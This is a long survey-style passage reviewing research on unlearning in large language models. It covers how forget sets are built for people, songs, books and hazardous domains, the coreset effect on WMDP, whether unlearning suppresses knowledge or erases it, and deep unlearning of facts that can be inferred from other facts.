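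*Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) treats constructing the forget set as a separate step before unlearning. This step is difficult because developers often can't search the original training data, and a person who asks for removal can't see which details the model memorised. Evaluators should still score unlearning on all the knowledge the model had about the entity before unlearning, rather than on the constructed set.

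### Questions drawn from the model

Ma and colleagues built the forget set from the model's own outputs. They gave the model a person's name, had it generate questions about that person, and kept only new questions that contained the name. The model then generated its most likely answer to each question and checked each question-answer pair repeatedly. The researchers kept the pairs that consistently passed.

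They tested this on models trained on TOFU's invented authors, because TOFU's 20 question-answer pairs about each author contain everything such a model could know about that author. They unlearned one author at a time, using either the original 20 pairs or 20 pairs drawn from the model. For NPO with a retain term on Llama 2, forget quality (the p-value from TOFU's comparison with a model that never saw the author) was 0.53 with the original pairs and 0.09 with the model's own. The average probability of the correct answers was 0.03 with the original pairs and 0.51 with the model's own. Testing with only the original pairs would therefore have overstated how well this method unlearns a person.

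Training the model to reply "I don't know" gave similar results with both sets, 0.30 and 0.28. But the model still picked the correct answer about half the time when it had to choose from a list, compared with 66% before unlearning, so it had mostly learned to refuse.

Ma and colleagues then improved the constructed sets in two ways. When they swapped in original pairs and kept the size at 20, forget quality rose for most methods and general ability held steady. When they added more of the model's own pairs, forget quality also rose, but general ability fell for every method except refusal training, probably because a larger set meant more training steps. Larger sets also took many more rounds of questioning to build. A set of 10 took one round and scored 0.21 on a text-similarity measure of coverage, while a set of 40 took about 36 rounds and scored 0.41.

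### Questions drawn from Wikipedia

Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *OPT-OUT*, used an outside source, Wikipedia, instead. Their dataset, ELUDe, covers 20 entities whose pages are among the most viewed, since models have probably memorised a lot about them. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into as many question-answer pairs as it could, and the researchers removed near-duplicates. This produced 15,651 forget samples, nearly 800 per entity. They did the same for up to ten neighbouring people per entity, chosen because their pages and the entity's page link to each other. This gave 90,954 retain samples from 144 neighbours.

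Training on retain samples preserved most of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. On Llama 3.1 8B, NPO without these samples raised the forgetting score from 45.5 to 89.7 out of 100 but lowered the retention score from 51.2 to 0. With them, it scored 82.6 on forgetting and 46.6 on retention. Choi and colleagues added a penalty for moving the parameters far from their starting values, which raised forgetting to 87.8 at the same level of retention.

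The forgetting score was computed on the forget set, so it shows little about facts the set left out. A Wikipedia page can omit things the model learned elsewhere and include things the model never learned.

### Missing facts and facts the model never learned

In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of two errors in choosing a forget set: "under unlearning", where the set omits facts the model knows, and "out-of-knowledge unlearning", where it includes facts the model never learned.

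For each of 20 TOFU authors, they took 15 question-answer pairs and divided them into three groups of five. They trained a model on two of the groups and held back the third. Then they ran gradient ascent on one of the groups the model had learned. After 60 steps, the average probability of the requested answers had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312. The probability of the other learned answers about the same authors had fallen to 0.624, which might look like partial forgetting. But answers about authors nobody had asked to remove had fallen almost as far, to 0.658. To separate forgetting from general damage, the researchers calculated:

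spread within the entity = rise in loss on the omitted facts − rise in loss on other authors' facts

This stayed near zero throughout. Removing five facts about a person had no specific effect on five other facts about the same person.

A repeat of the run added the held-back group to the unlearning request. The score for the requested answers that the model had learned ended at 0.292, hardly lower than before, but the score for answers about other authors fell to 0.412 instead of 0.658. The damage looked much smaller when measured by wording, as the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell only from 0.640 to 0.609.

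A formula for a single training step helps explain the damage:

change in loss on set D ≈ learning rate × (gradient on the forget set · gradient on D)

The gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, and the dot product of two gradients measures how far their directions agree. The gradient for facts the model had learned overlapped little with the gradient for other authors, but the overlap was much larger for facts it had never learned. Because there was no specific memory to erase, the update acted on abilities that the model also uses for other answers.

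### How CONFS builds a forget set

Kim and colleagues designed CONFS to avoid both errors by asking the model what it knows and then checking the answers. For Ada Brandt it would work as follows:

1. The model gets only her name and lists everything it remembers about her. It does this five times.
2. GPT-4o splits the lists into single facts, each with a person, a relation and a value, such as "Ada Brandt, wrote, *The Salt Road*".
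3. If a value has details of its own, such as a book's publication year, the model gets a follow-up question about them. If it doesn't know, the questioning stops there.
4. GPT-4o turns each fact into one or two questions.
5. The model answers each question five times. A separate language model compares these answers with the recorded one, and the question is out if they contradict it too often.

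The last step checks the model's answers for consistency, not accuracy. If the model always gives the same wrong birthplace for Ada Brandt, that answer stays in the forget set, because users would otherwise keep seeing it.

Kim and colleagues used the 400 question-answer pairs that TOFU has for the 20 authors as a reference, and counted a match only when both the attribute and its value agreed. In the table, recall is the share of reference pairs that a set recovers, precision is the share of the set's items that match the reference, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

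| Forget set | Items | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall by a pretrained model | 392 | 0.177 | 0.094 | 0.123 |
| RWKU's procedure | 4,000 | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.195 |
| CONFS without the consistency check | 757 | 0.375 | 0.227 | 0.283 |
| CONFS | 300 | 0.378 | 0.430 | 0.402 |

The 4,000-item set recovered less of the reference than the 300-item set. The score of 0.402 is a low estimate, because a reference answer that gives a name and birthplace together doesn't match two separate questions about them. In more than half of the misses, CONFS had found at least part of the answer. But gaps remain, and the experiment with omitted facts gives little reason to expect that forgetting will spread to them.

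The reference pairs did not always give the better outcome. When Kim and colleagues ran gradient ascent with each set, CONFS produced slightly less forgetting but did much less damage to answers about other authors. The probability of the forgotten answers fell from 0.990 to 0.303 with the reference pairs and to 0.372 with CONFS. The probability of answers about other authors fell to 0.331 with the reference pairs and to 0.621 with CONFS.

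### Does the construction matter for real people?

For famous people, the evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues also compared CONFS with RWKU's own forget sets on ten of RWKU's targets. With gradient ascent, the score on direct questions fell from 0.521 to 0.060 with CONFS and 0.065 with RWKU's sets. With NPO, both ended at 0.080. Only refusal training produced a clear difference, ending at 0.368 with CONFS and 0.525 with RWKU's sets. When the unlearning method is forceful, the choice of forget set can apparently matter very little, at least on questions like these.

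Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, found much larger differences on eight famous people. Their method, MAGE, asks the model about a person ten times, notes which names keep coming up, and asks again about those. It then writes questions about pairs of names that the model links. The researchers compared MAGE with three other forget sets and kept the number of training steps roughly equal. These are the results for NPO on Llama 2, with all scores out of 100:

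| Forget set | Questions about the target | Questions about neighbours | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.8 | 69.0 | 40.6 |
| Self-questioning, as in Ma and colleagues | 68.4 | 67.9 | 46.6 |
| RWKU | 64.0 | 65.1 | 40.5 |
| ELUDe | 36.9 | 45.3 | 15.3 |
| MAGE | 33.0 | 40.4 | 16.6 |

The score on the target ranged from 33.0 to 68.4 across forget sets, even with the same method and about the same amount of training. But the two sets that removed the most also cut the model's general trivia score by more than half, so part of the apparent forgetting may be general damage.

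MAGE also has gaps. On TOFU's invented authors, it recovered book titles and awards that self-questioning missed, but not the parents' jobs, which self-questioning found. Because MAGE follows names, it can overlook facts that don't involve one.

Li and colleagues also varied the share of true statements in MAGE's forget sets from 0% to 100%, and the results of gradient ascent hardly changed. This seems to conflict with the damage that Kim and colleagues found from facts the model had never learned. The results may be compatible, because a false statement generated by the model can still reflect what it has learned, whereas the held-back TOFU facts were new to it. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

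The unlearning method can also leave gaps. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) argues that editing facts one at a time pushes the parameters in conflicting directions, so some facts about the person survive. The researchers take facts from Wikidata, a public database, add paraphrases, drop redundant prompts, and train the remaining edits to change the parameters in the same direction. They report removing entities with only tens of prompts, so good coverage may not need thousands of examples.

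### Songs and books

Someone who asks for a book to be removed from a model may want the model to forget the characters and plot, or may only want it to stop reproducing the text. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLEANSLATE, a benchmark for the narrower request, which contains 50 books and 4,616 songs from the American Billboard Hot 100 charts. After unlearning, a model should no longer reproduce the requested works, but its ability to reproduce other works should not change. It should still be able to answer questions about the content of the requested works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

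The test gives the model 100 characters of a work and measures the probability that it generates the next 100 exactly. A passage counts as extractable if that probability is at least one in a thousand.

Finding the text to unlearn is hard because song lyrics appear in many places besides lyrics sites. Lyrics from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. In one training corpus, pieces of the song appear in at least 147 documents. Some of a song's text may also be older than the song. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" quotes a poem from 1910, so a corpus that predates the song already contained part of its lyrics.

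Jha and colleagues picked 50 works that each model could reproduce and used search tools to collect matching text from training corpora. They then ran SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO, on the retrieved text. When they searched the pretraining corpus with BM25, a standard keyword search, extractable passages fell by an average of 21.4% for the requested works and 23.4% for other works across six models. The results varied widely between models. The drops were 29% for requested works and 51% for others in Llama 3.1 8B, and 43% and 31% in OLMo 3 32B, while two of the smaller models barely changed.

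Poor search results can't fully explain the weak suppression. On three of the models, using the BM25 sets, SimNPO removed 10.5% of the requested passages, while another method, UNDIAL, removed 98.2%. But UNDIAL also removed 83.5% of the passages from works nobody had asked to suppress. When Jha and colleagues gave SimNPO the exact test passages, it removed 99.4% of the requested passages and 86.3% of the others, so even the exact text did not make the removal selective. They suspect that the works share too much language in the training data. Scoring only the requested works would have made both UNDIAL's result and SimNPO's result with the exact passages look like near-total successes.

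### Common facts are harder to remove

How often a fact appears in the training data also affects how well unlearning works. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small language models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. The biographies of about a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the rest. They then made the models unlearn question-answer pairs about people from one group or the other, and tested them on answering questions and completing sentences from the biographies.

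In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups, but accuracy on the completion test stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent group. With gradient ascent, the gap between the two tests widened in larger models. These models stopped answering the questions but kept more of the biographies, so testing only with questions would have missed most of what remained.

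Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern when they unlearned real facts, such as capital cities, from OLMo 7B, a model with public training data. The frequent facts, which appeared at least 100 times as often as the infrequent ones, survived unlearning better. The invented biographies are better evidence that frequency itself matters, because real facts also differ in other ways. A famous capital, for example, is linked to many other facts.

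The choice of entities can make a benchmark easier or harder. A model learns about TOFU's fictitious writers through a short round of fine-tuning, whereas the people in ELUDe and RWKU are famous and appear all over the web. Ma and colleagues compared the two kinds of entity and concluded that fine-tuned knowledge is more fragile. For three of the five methods they tried, unlearning one fine-tuned person did more damage to knowledge about other fine-tuned people than to knowledge from pretraining. Success on TOFU may therefore not carry over to someone who appears thousands of times in the pretraining data. A method that fails on a celebrity may still work on a private person with a small online presence.

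### Grouping the training data by person

Unlearning methods often process a forget example about one person alongside a retain example about someone unrelated. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, tried keeping related examples together. Their scheme, MELU, processes a forget example about the Florentine historian Benedetto Varchi with a retain example about Florence, for example.

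The MELU experiments used 20 little-known people, with 98 forget examples and 1,801 retain examples. When combined with a method that trains the model to prefer "I don't know", MELU raised the forgetting score by 12% over ordinary cycling through the retain set, with no loss of other knowledge. The gain with NPO was small. All of these comparisons used the same forget set, so they are evidence about how to use a forget set, not which one to choose.

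Bushipaka and colleagues also advise against using just one retain example per forget example, because the model then forgot very little. But those runs had about an eighteenth as many training examples per pass. When the researchers extended one of them from 4 passes to 100, the model reached a forgetting score of 0.79 out of 1 and kept its other knowledge. Short training probably explains much of the original failure.

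### Domains without a name

All of these constructions start from something definite, such as a person's name, a Wikipedia page or the lyrics of a song, but a hazardous domain has no such starting point. Even a harmless subject with a name, such as sourdough, is hard to cover by search. A model may have learned about fermentation from texts on brewing and about gluten from texts on nutrition, and a search for "sourdough" would find neither. WMDP's cybersecurity corpus, also built by keyword search, appears to have similar gaps. CLEANSLATE shows that unlearning with search-based forget sets can also suppress a lot of material outside the request, although it measured exact wording rather than knowledge.

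Asking the model what it knows doesn't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues limit CONFS to facts about entities and say that procedural knowledge would need a different approach. For example, a question and answer can cover the fact that bread needs steam in the oven, but the ability to work out why a loaf failed is harder to put in a list.

None of these studies tested hazardous material, but their findings suggest some risks. A corpus of specialist papers will probably contain details that the model never learned, and trying to remove them could damage the model without making it safer. The same corpus may leave out background knowledge that the model learned from ordinary textbooks, which is likely to be common in the training data and so harder to remove than the specialist details. If the test questions are mostly about rare details, a model could score close to chance while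 keeping much of the common knowledge that the domain depends on.

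## Why does a random 5% of a hazardous corpus seem to be enough?

Discarding most of the forget set makes almost no difference to the score on WMDP. This is unexpected because the experiments on people and books suggest that forgetting barely spreads beyond the facts in the forget set, so a much smaller set should severely weaken unlearning. Pal and colleagues ran RMU and NPO on Zephyr-7B, an open language model from 2023, with either the full forget set or a random part of it. They drew each random part five times and tested every model on all of WMDP's questions in the subject being unlearned. The table gives the average percentage of wrong answers. Random guessing would get 75% wrong.

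| Forget set | RMU, biology | NPO, biology | RMU, cybersecurity | NPO, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.35 | 35.35 | 55.51 | 55.51 |
| Full set | 69.46 | 74.11 | 73.57 | 68.19 |
| Random 10% | 72.43 | 74.50 | 73.96 | 68.21 |
| Random 5% | 72.03 | 72.47 | 73.32 | 67.19 |

Unlearning biology with RMU raised the share of wrong answers from 35.35% to 69.46% with the full forget set and to 72.03% with a random 5% of it. If we correct for guessing, the model could answer about 53% of the questions before unlearning, 7% after unlearning with the full set and 4% after unlearning with the random 5%. General ability held up about as well in both cases, with the MMLU score falling from 58.5% to 57.5% with the full set and to 56.7% with the random 5%. RMU did well even with 1% of the documents, while NPO needed about 5%. Pal and colleagues call this a *coreset effect*,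 where a coreset is a small part of a dataset that works as well as the whole.

Choosing the documents carefully made little difference. Pal and colleagues tried three selection rules. One favoured documents with a large effect on the parameters, another favoured documents at a typical distance from the centre of a cluster of similar ones, and the third favoured documents the model seemed to have memorised best. With RMU on biology, the model gave 72.6%, 73.8% and 69.5% wrong answers using these 5% sets, compared with an average of 72.0% using random sets, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

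The effect was much less stable on MUSE's news articles. When RMU used a random 5% of the forget set, the score on questions about the forgotten articles averaged 13.0, with a standard deviation of 17.2. Using the full set gave a score of 54.7, and a model retrained without the articles scored 33.3. Some random samples must therefore have lowered the score far below the retrained model's, which is a failure if the aim is to delete data.

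### Thirty documents, twenty times each

The "full" set in the WMDP experiments is only 600 documents per subject, so 5% is 30 documents and 1% is six. Pal and colleagues ran RMU over the 600 documents once, the 30 documents 20 times and the six documents 100 times. Each case comes to 600 document passes, so the small sets did not benefit from more training in total.

The small subsets needed repetition to match the full set, and the six documents took more than 70 passes. The finding is therefore that 30 documents processed 20 times lower the score as much as 600 documents processed once. The other 570 documents may still have something to add, because one pass may not use everything in them. The figures also don't show that a smaller set is better. The random 5% led by 2.6 points with RMU on biology, which is only about 1.4 standard deviations, and the full set did better with NPO.

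To look for other differences between the models, Pal and colleagues blended the parameters of a model unlearned on the full set with those of a model unlearned on a random part, in varying proportions. The share of wrong answers stayed roughly constant, so both sets seem to change the model in a similar way, although this check uses the same WMDP questions and can't detect differences in untested knowledge. Adversarial prompts raised the accuracy of both models by about 21 or 22 points. But in some settings, models unlearned on small parts regained their scores faster than those unlearned on the full set when later trained on unrelated data, so a random 5% can match the full set on the benchmark and still give a less durable result.

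### Keywords without sentences

To explain the effect, Pal and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model pick out keywords from the biology documents, then ran RMU on the keywords alone, in their original order. An article on bread, for example, might be reduced to "flour starter gluten oven crust". The keywords produced most of the rise in wrong answers that the full documents did. However, these runs made 300 passes, compared with 20 for the random 5%, so they don't show that keywords work as efficiently as full text.

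The keywords were chosen by o1, which was instructed to mark every word related to chemistry, biology or disease, even if it had nothing to do with a hazard. Much of the drop on WMDP therefore doesn't depend on sentences that state hazardous facts, or any facts at all.

The published sample outputs suggest the same thing. Pal and colleagues prompted their unlearned models with the openings of two passages from the biology corpus, one about the bacteria that laboratories most often find in urine samples and the other about a way of delivering vaccines. The models unlearned on the full set, on a random 5% and on keywords all continued with gibberish, such as stray punctuation or the word "were" repeated. Pal and colleagues present this as evidence that unlearning worked.

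Both passages describe ordinary medicine, however, and a model that had lost only hazardous knowledge should be able to continue them sensibly. Two examples can't show how often the model fails on such text. They also come from the forget corpus, so RMU was working as designed. If an expert adds a paper to the corpus because of one hazardous paragraph, RMU disrupts the paper's introduction as well.

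A random 5% of the documents contains about 14% of the distinct keywords in the full set. Pal and colleagues suggest that this disproportionately large share makes small sets effective, but it doesn't fully explain why the score falls as far as it does with the full set, since about 86% of the keywords are missing. Either a few common words account for most of the effect, or the disruption spreads to related words that the sample doesn't contain.

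### Forgetting or suppression?

The effect of unlearning on the model must have spread beyond the sample, because 30 documents are very unlikely to contain the answers to most of the 1,273 biology questions. An encouraging possible explanation for this coreset effect is that unlearning generalises well, so a method can remove a whole body of knowledge after processing a few examples. WMDP's design assumes that this is possible. A discouraging possible explanation is that the model breaks down whenever a text uses the subject's vocabulary, which a multiple-choice test can't distinguish from forgetting.

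Harmless text that uses the same vocabulary can help separate the explanations. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* describes a test that replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with a frequent term from the biology forget corpus, leaving the correct answer in place. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by about 19% after RMU, and by 28% and 51% after two versions of NPO. Losing some hazardous knowledge would not by itself explain these failures. The researchers compare the term to a trigger and argue that current methods hide knowledge rather than erase it.

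In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw the more favourable conclusion that unlearning depends on the meaning of the documents and not their surface wording. They damaged or rewrote the biology documents before running RMU on Zephyr-7B. The model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 63.9% before unlearning and 32.3% after unlearning with the clean documents. It was 33.8% when they masked a random 30% of the text, and 31.4% when a language model rewrote the documents. More than 93% of the wrong answers given after unlearning on the altered text overlapped with those of the model unlearned on clean text.

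Their experiments don't separate meaning from vocabulary very well. The rewritten example they show keeps 94.5% of the words that a language model had judged most relevant to biosecurity. Running RMU on those words alone worked about as well as running it on the full text, as one would expect if the vocabulary were responsible. The wrong answers could also overlap because damaged models tend to fall back on the same answer letter, which would make them fail the same questions whatever they have forgotten.

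On balance, the evidence suggests that suppression is a large part of what RMU and NPO do in these experiments. It doesn't rule out some real forgetting, since a model could lose facts and also break down on the words around them. General damage to the model isn't the explanation, because RMU left the overall MMLU score nearly intact. But that score averages so many subjects that a loss confined to biology would hardly change it.

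Suppression may still be useful to a developer, because a model that produces nonsense about a subject can't help anyone with it while the suppression lasts. But a score near chance doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, and the suppression may not extend to questions that avoid the usual terms.

### How much of a subject does a random sample cover?

Pal and colleagues hypothesize that a small sample is enough because the documents in a forget corpus are redundant, so a few of them can stand in for the rest. They expect that the coreset effect might shrink significantly if the documents were unrelated. They also suspect that this redundancy makes the benchmarks easier than realistic unlearning tasks, and they call for future benchmarks that account for the size of the forget set.

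A random sample from a redundant corpus will usually touch almost every topic. Suppose a corpus on baking has 1,000 documents, 50 on each of 20 topics, such as starters, shaping and crusts. A random 5% is 50 documents. The chance that none of them is about crusts is

(950/1,000) × (949/999) × … × (901/951) ≈ 0.07

The sample will miss one or two of the 20 topics on average. As with the image classifiers, repeating the draw doesn't help much, because the chance that crusts are absent from all five samples is about one in 500,000.

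If unlearning a single document erased everything the model knew about that document's topic, but nothing about other topics, a random 5% could still seem to be enough. A model that could answer 60% of the test questions before unlearning could still answer about 4% afterwards, because the sample missed 7% of the topics. With guessing, its accuracy would be about 28%, which looks like success. If the forget set instead left out five topics and included every document on the other 15, accuracy after the same method would be about 36% overall and 70% on the five missing topics. A good result with a random 5% is therefore weak evidence about topics that the forget set leaves out entirely.

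Pal and colleagues used smaller samples than the one in this example. If their 600 documents fell into 20 equal topics, a random 30 would miss a given topic about 21% of the time. Six documents would cover at most six topics, unless some dealt with several. Coverage alone therefore can't easily explain RMU's success with 1%. That result is better evidence of spread than the 5% result, but it doesn't show whether the model forgot the other topics or broke down on their vocabulary.

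### The cybersecurity corpus and its questions

Another oddity in the cybersecurity results is that the forget corpus seems to contain few of the answers. In *SHRED*'s keyword search, only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers shared a longer word with the corpus, compared with 92.9% for biology. *SHRED* then examined the first five cybersecurity matches. In four, the answer and the document shared a common word such as "special" or "address" but were otherwise unrelated. In the fifth, the document taught a pattern from which a model might work out the answer.

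From these five cases, *SHRED* estimates that the corpus teaches the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. This estimate is very rough. One-fifth of 46.1% is 9%, and with only one genuine match among five cases, the true share of genuine matches could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. But a corpus that taught most of the answers would probably have produced a much better match.

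When the search used words from the questions instead of the answers, it found a match for 99.9% of the cybersecurity questions. These words are also common in general prose, so the matches don't show that the corpus and the questions share knowledge. But the questions share vocabulary with the corpus even where the answers do not, so suppression could lower the score even if the corpus doesn't cover the facts.

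The two methods' results fit this account. RMU with 30 random documents lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 44.5% to 26.7%, close to chance. The method introduced in *SHRED*, which acts mainly on the words in each document that the model finds hardest to predict, lowered it by only three to five points. The explanation in *SHRED* is that RMU disrupts reasoning about the whole domain, whether or not the model learned it from the corpus. This explanation makes the poor result of the paper's own method on this benchmark look better, but it agrees with the keyword experiments.

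The coreset effect seems even stranger given how little useful text many of the documents contain. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that many documents in the cybersecurity corpora are text copies of GitHub pages, with at most three meaningful sentences among the menu and button labels. If most of the documents are like this, a random 30 may contain only a few dozen useful sentences. It seems unlikely that RMU brings the score close to chance by removing the particular facts in those sentences.

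A test of remaining knowledge has to go beyond the forget corpus, so *SHRED* is right not to dismiss WMDP because of the mismatch. But the mismatch does affect how to interpret a low score, which can come from real removal or from a broader disruption of the domain.

### Forget sets written from the name of a domain

If 30 documents are enough, a developer may not need an expert's corpus at all. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, had GPT-4o-mini write forget sets from nothing more than the name of a domain. For "baking", the procedure would work like this:

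1. The model divides baking into 10 subdomains, such as bread and pastry.
2. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students. This makes 800 bullet points.
3. It writes five textbook chapters on each bullet point, or 4,000 chapters in total.
4. The researchers split the chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest.

Zhu and colleagues compared these textbook sets with WMDP's expert corpora and two simpler alternatives. One was a set of documents that GPT-4o-mini had filtered from large web collections, and the other was a list of key facts that it wrote when given the name of the domain. They applied RMU, representation rerouting (RR), and erasure of language memory (ELM) to Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. RR pushes the model's internal representations of forget text away from their original values, and ELM trains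 the model to write about the subject as if it knew little about it. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where chance is 25%.

| Forget set | Mistral, RMU | Llama 3, RMU | Llama 3, RR | Llama 3, ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Expert corpus | 30.9 | 27.8 | 29.2 | 56.7 |
| Textbook | 30.9 | 49.2 | 37.7 | 45.0 |
| Filtered web documents | 31.7 | 56.7 | 26.8 | 39.6 |
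| List of key facts | 45.7 | 71.2 | 67.2 | 51.3 |

Text about the subject does not always work as a forget set. On Mistral with RMU, the textbook set did as well as the expert corpus. On Llama 3 with the same method, the model still answered nearly half the questions correctly after unlearning with the textbook set, and the list of key facts had no effect. With ELM, the ranking of the forget sets was nearly reversed, and the expert corpus came last. Low accuracy sometimes came with a large loss of general ability. With RR, the filtered documents brought Llama 3 close to chance, but its scores on general tests fell by an average of 17%.

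Results differ between forget sets partly because the settings differ. Zhu and colleagues tried many settings for each combination and picked the best by a score that weights forgetting and general ability equally. A high accuracy in the table may mean that stronger settings would have removed more knowledge but done too much damage to the model's general ability.

These runs also used small random samples. RMU trained for at most 100 steps with four examples per step, so it used no more than 400 of the 20,000 textbook sentences, or 2%. That was enough for Mistral but not for Llama 3. So the coreset effect that Pal and colleagues found on one model may be weaker on another, at least when the forget set doesn't come from experts.

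The textbook procedure tries to cover a subject broadly, and Zhu and colleagues tested whether this breadth helps. They removed the bullet points, then the audiences, then the subdomains, making the sentences more alike at each step. On biology, the average combined score for forgetting and general ability was 17.8 with the full procedure and between 12.7 and 14.2 with the reduced versions. On cybersecurity, it stayed between 16.9 and 17.8. Variety apparently helps in biology, where the forget corpus and the questions match fairly well, and makes no difference in cybersecurity, where they match badly. Two subjects are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if the cybersecurity score depended mainly on recognising the subject.

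The textbook set even worked better than original text when the target was the Harry Potter novels. With RMU on Llama 3, accuracy on questions about the books fell from 75.6% to 26.2% with the textbook set and to 36.8% with excerpts from the novels. The excerpts also cut the model's score on school mathematics from 75.3% to 20.6%, while the textbook set left it at 73.3%. A forget set doesn't have to contain the text from which the model learned a subject, which helps developers who can't find that text.

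The most useful comparison would draw random, entity-level and concept-level forget sets from one hazardous corpus and test the same unlearning method on each, but no published study seems to have done this. Zhu and colleagues varied who or what wrote the forget set, and Pal and colleagues varied its size. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) formally defines a domain-level target, which includes everything tied to a coherent subject, and an instance-level target, which includes only particular statements. These definitions can't show how much the choice of target changes a WMDP score.

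Such a study would need to keep the size of the forget set and the amount of training constant. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) did this when it compared two kinds of forget set, each with 236 examples and five training passes. It found that selected supporting facts improved forgetting but did some damage to nearby knowledge. Such a study would also need to report results by topic, because an average over all questions can hide the topics that a forget set missed.

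## Can a model work out a deleted fact from facts left in place?

A small random sample can cover every topic in a subject but leave out most of the individual facts, and the omitted facts may imply the sampled ones. Suppose a model no longer answers whether Ada and Clara Brandt are sisters, but still gives the same two parents for each. Anyone can infer the deleted fact from those answers.

Researchers usually write such facts as *triples* of a subject, a relation and an object. The triple (Ada Brandt, mother, Ida Brandt) means that Ida is Ada's mother. Many triples together form a *knowledge graph*, in which people, places and things are points and relations are the lines between them. With rules, new triples follow from old ones. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give this example from an invented family:

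(Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross) and (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross) → (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross)

The rule has exceptions in real life, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, but Wu and colleagues treat it as certain. They call the unlearning *superficial* if a model loses the fact about Camila's child but keeps the other two. *Deep unlearning* requires that the deleted fact no longer follows from the facts the model retains.

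This requirement makes sense only if the aim is to remove knowledge. If someone only wants to delete one document's influence, unlearning hasn't failed just because the model can still infer the fact from other facts.

### How much has to go along with one fact

Wu and colleagues define a *minimal deep unlearning set* as a set of facts whose removal makes the target impossible to deduce. The set is minimal because restoring any one of those facts would make the target deducible again.

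Suppose the model also knows that Camila has a daughter, Nora, and that Nora is Wyatt's sister. By the study's rules, these two facts also imply that Wyatt is Camila's child. A minimal set now has to contain the target, one of the two facts about Xavier and one of the two facts about Nora, so there are four such sets. The study's *recall* measure uses whichever set the method came closest to removing:

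recall = largest share of any minimal deep unlearning set that the method removed

accuracy = share of the facts outside that set that the model still knows

A method that removed only the target would have a recall of 1/3. If it also removed both facts about Xavier, recall would rise only to 2/3, because the path through Nora would be intact. Accuracy would also fall, because one of those removals was unnecessary.

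Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, wrote 48 rules, and fine-tuned four language models on the facts. They then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little other loss. But no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. With recall of at least 0.8, the best accuracy was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B. At that accuracy, the model lost on average about 160 of its roughly 700 other facts to forget one. Accuracy fell more on other family relationships than on biographical details such as birth years.

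These models were small, and the larger ones did somewhat better. The family setting is also unusually demanding, because facts about relatives imply one another in so many ways that deep unlearning of one fact could require removing more than ten.

### Judging a fact together with its supports

Facts about the real world rarely follow from strict rules, and a model may have learned them only partly. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the rules with a judge and accounted for the model's confidence. They used YAGO3-10, a public knowledge graph of over a million facts, and chose 200 target facts that each model had learned. For each target, they collected a *supporting subgraph* made up of the facts the model still accepts that link the target's subject to its object in at most three steps.

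To decide whether the model accepts a fact, they look at the probabilities it gives to "yes", "no" and "unknown", and compute the entropy:

H = −(p_yes log₂ p_yes + p_no log₂ p_no + p_unknown log₂ p_unknown)

The entropy is zero when the model is certain. With 90% on "yes" and the rest split evenly, it is about 0.57. A fact enters the subgraph if "yes" is the most likely answer and the entropy is at most 1. OpenAI's o4-mini then rates how strongly the subgraph supports the target on a scale from 0 to 5, without using outside knowledge. The final score is the average relative fall in this rating after unlearning, so 1 means no support is left and 0 means no change.

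The table gives results for Llama 3 8B when the forget set consisted of questions and the methods trained only a small number of added parameters. The middle columns compare the score for the target alone with the score for its whole subgraph.

| Method | Target alone | With supporting subgraph | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Ascent on forget set, descent on retain set | 0.433 | 0.324 | 99.3% |
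| Gradient ascent | 0.145 | 0.096 | 99.6% |
| SCRUB | 0.108 | 0.032 | 87.8% |
| Random labels | 0.091 | 0.059 | 96.8% |

The score was lower with the subgraph in all 40 combinations of model, method and training format that Wei and colleagues tried. They emphasise that it fell by more than 30% in over half of them, but some of these percentages mean little because the method had barely worked by either measure. In one such case, the score fell by 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007. The results for NPO on Llama 3 are more informative. Scoring the target alone overstated the method's success by about 0.1 when the forget set consisted of questions, and by about 0.17 when it consisted of sentences (0.181, compared with 0.010 with the subgraph).

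The study's score mixes real deductions with rewordings and good guesses. One deleted fact was that the footballer Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C., and its support was that he worked at Wanderers F.C., which is nearly the same statement. Another was that Bridgewater Township lies in Somerset County, and its support was that a neighbouring town does, which makes the deleted fact likely but doesn't prove it.

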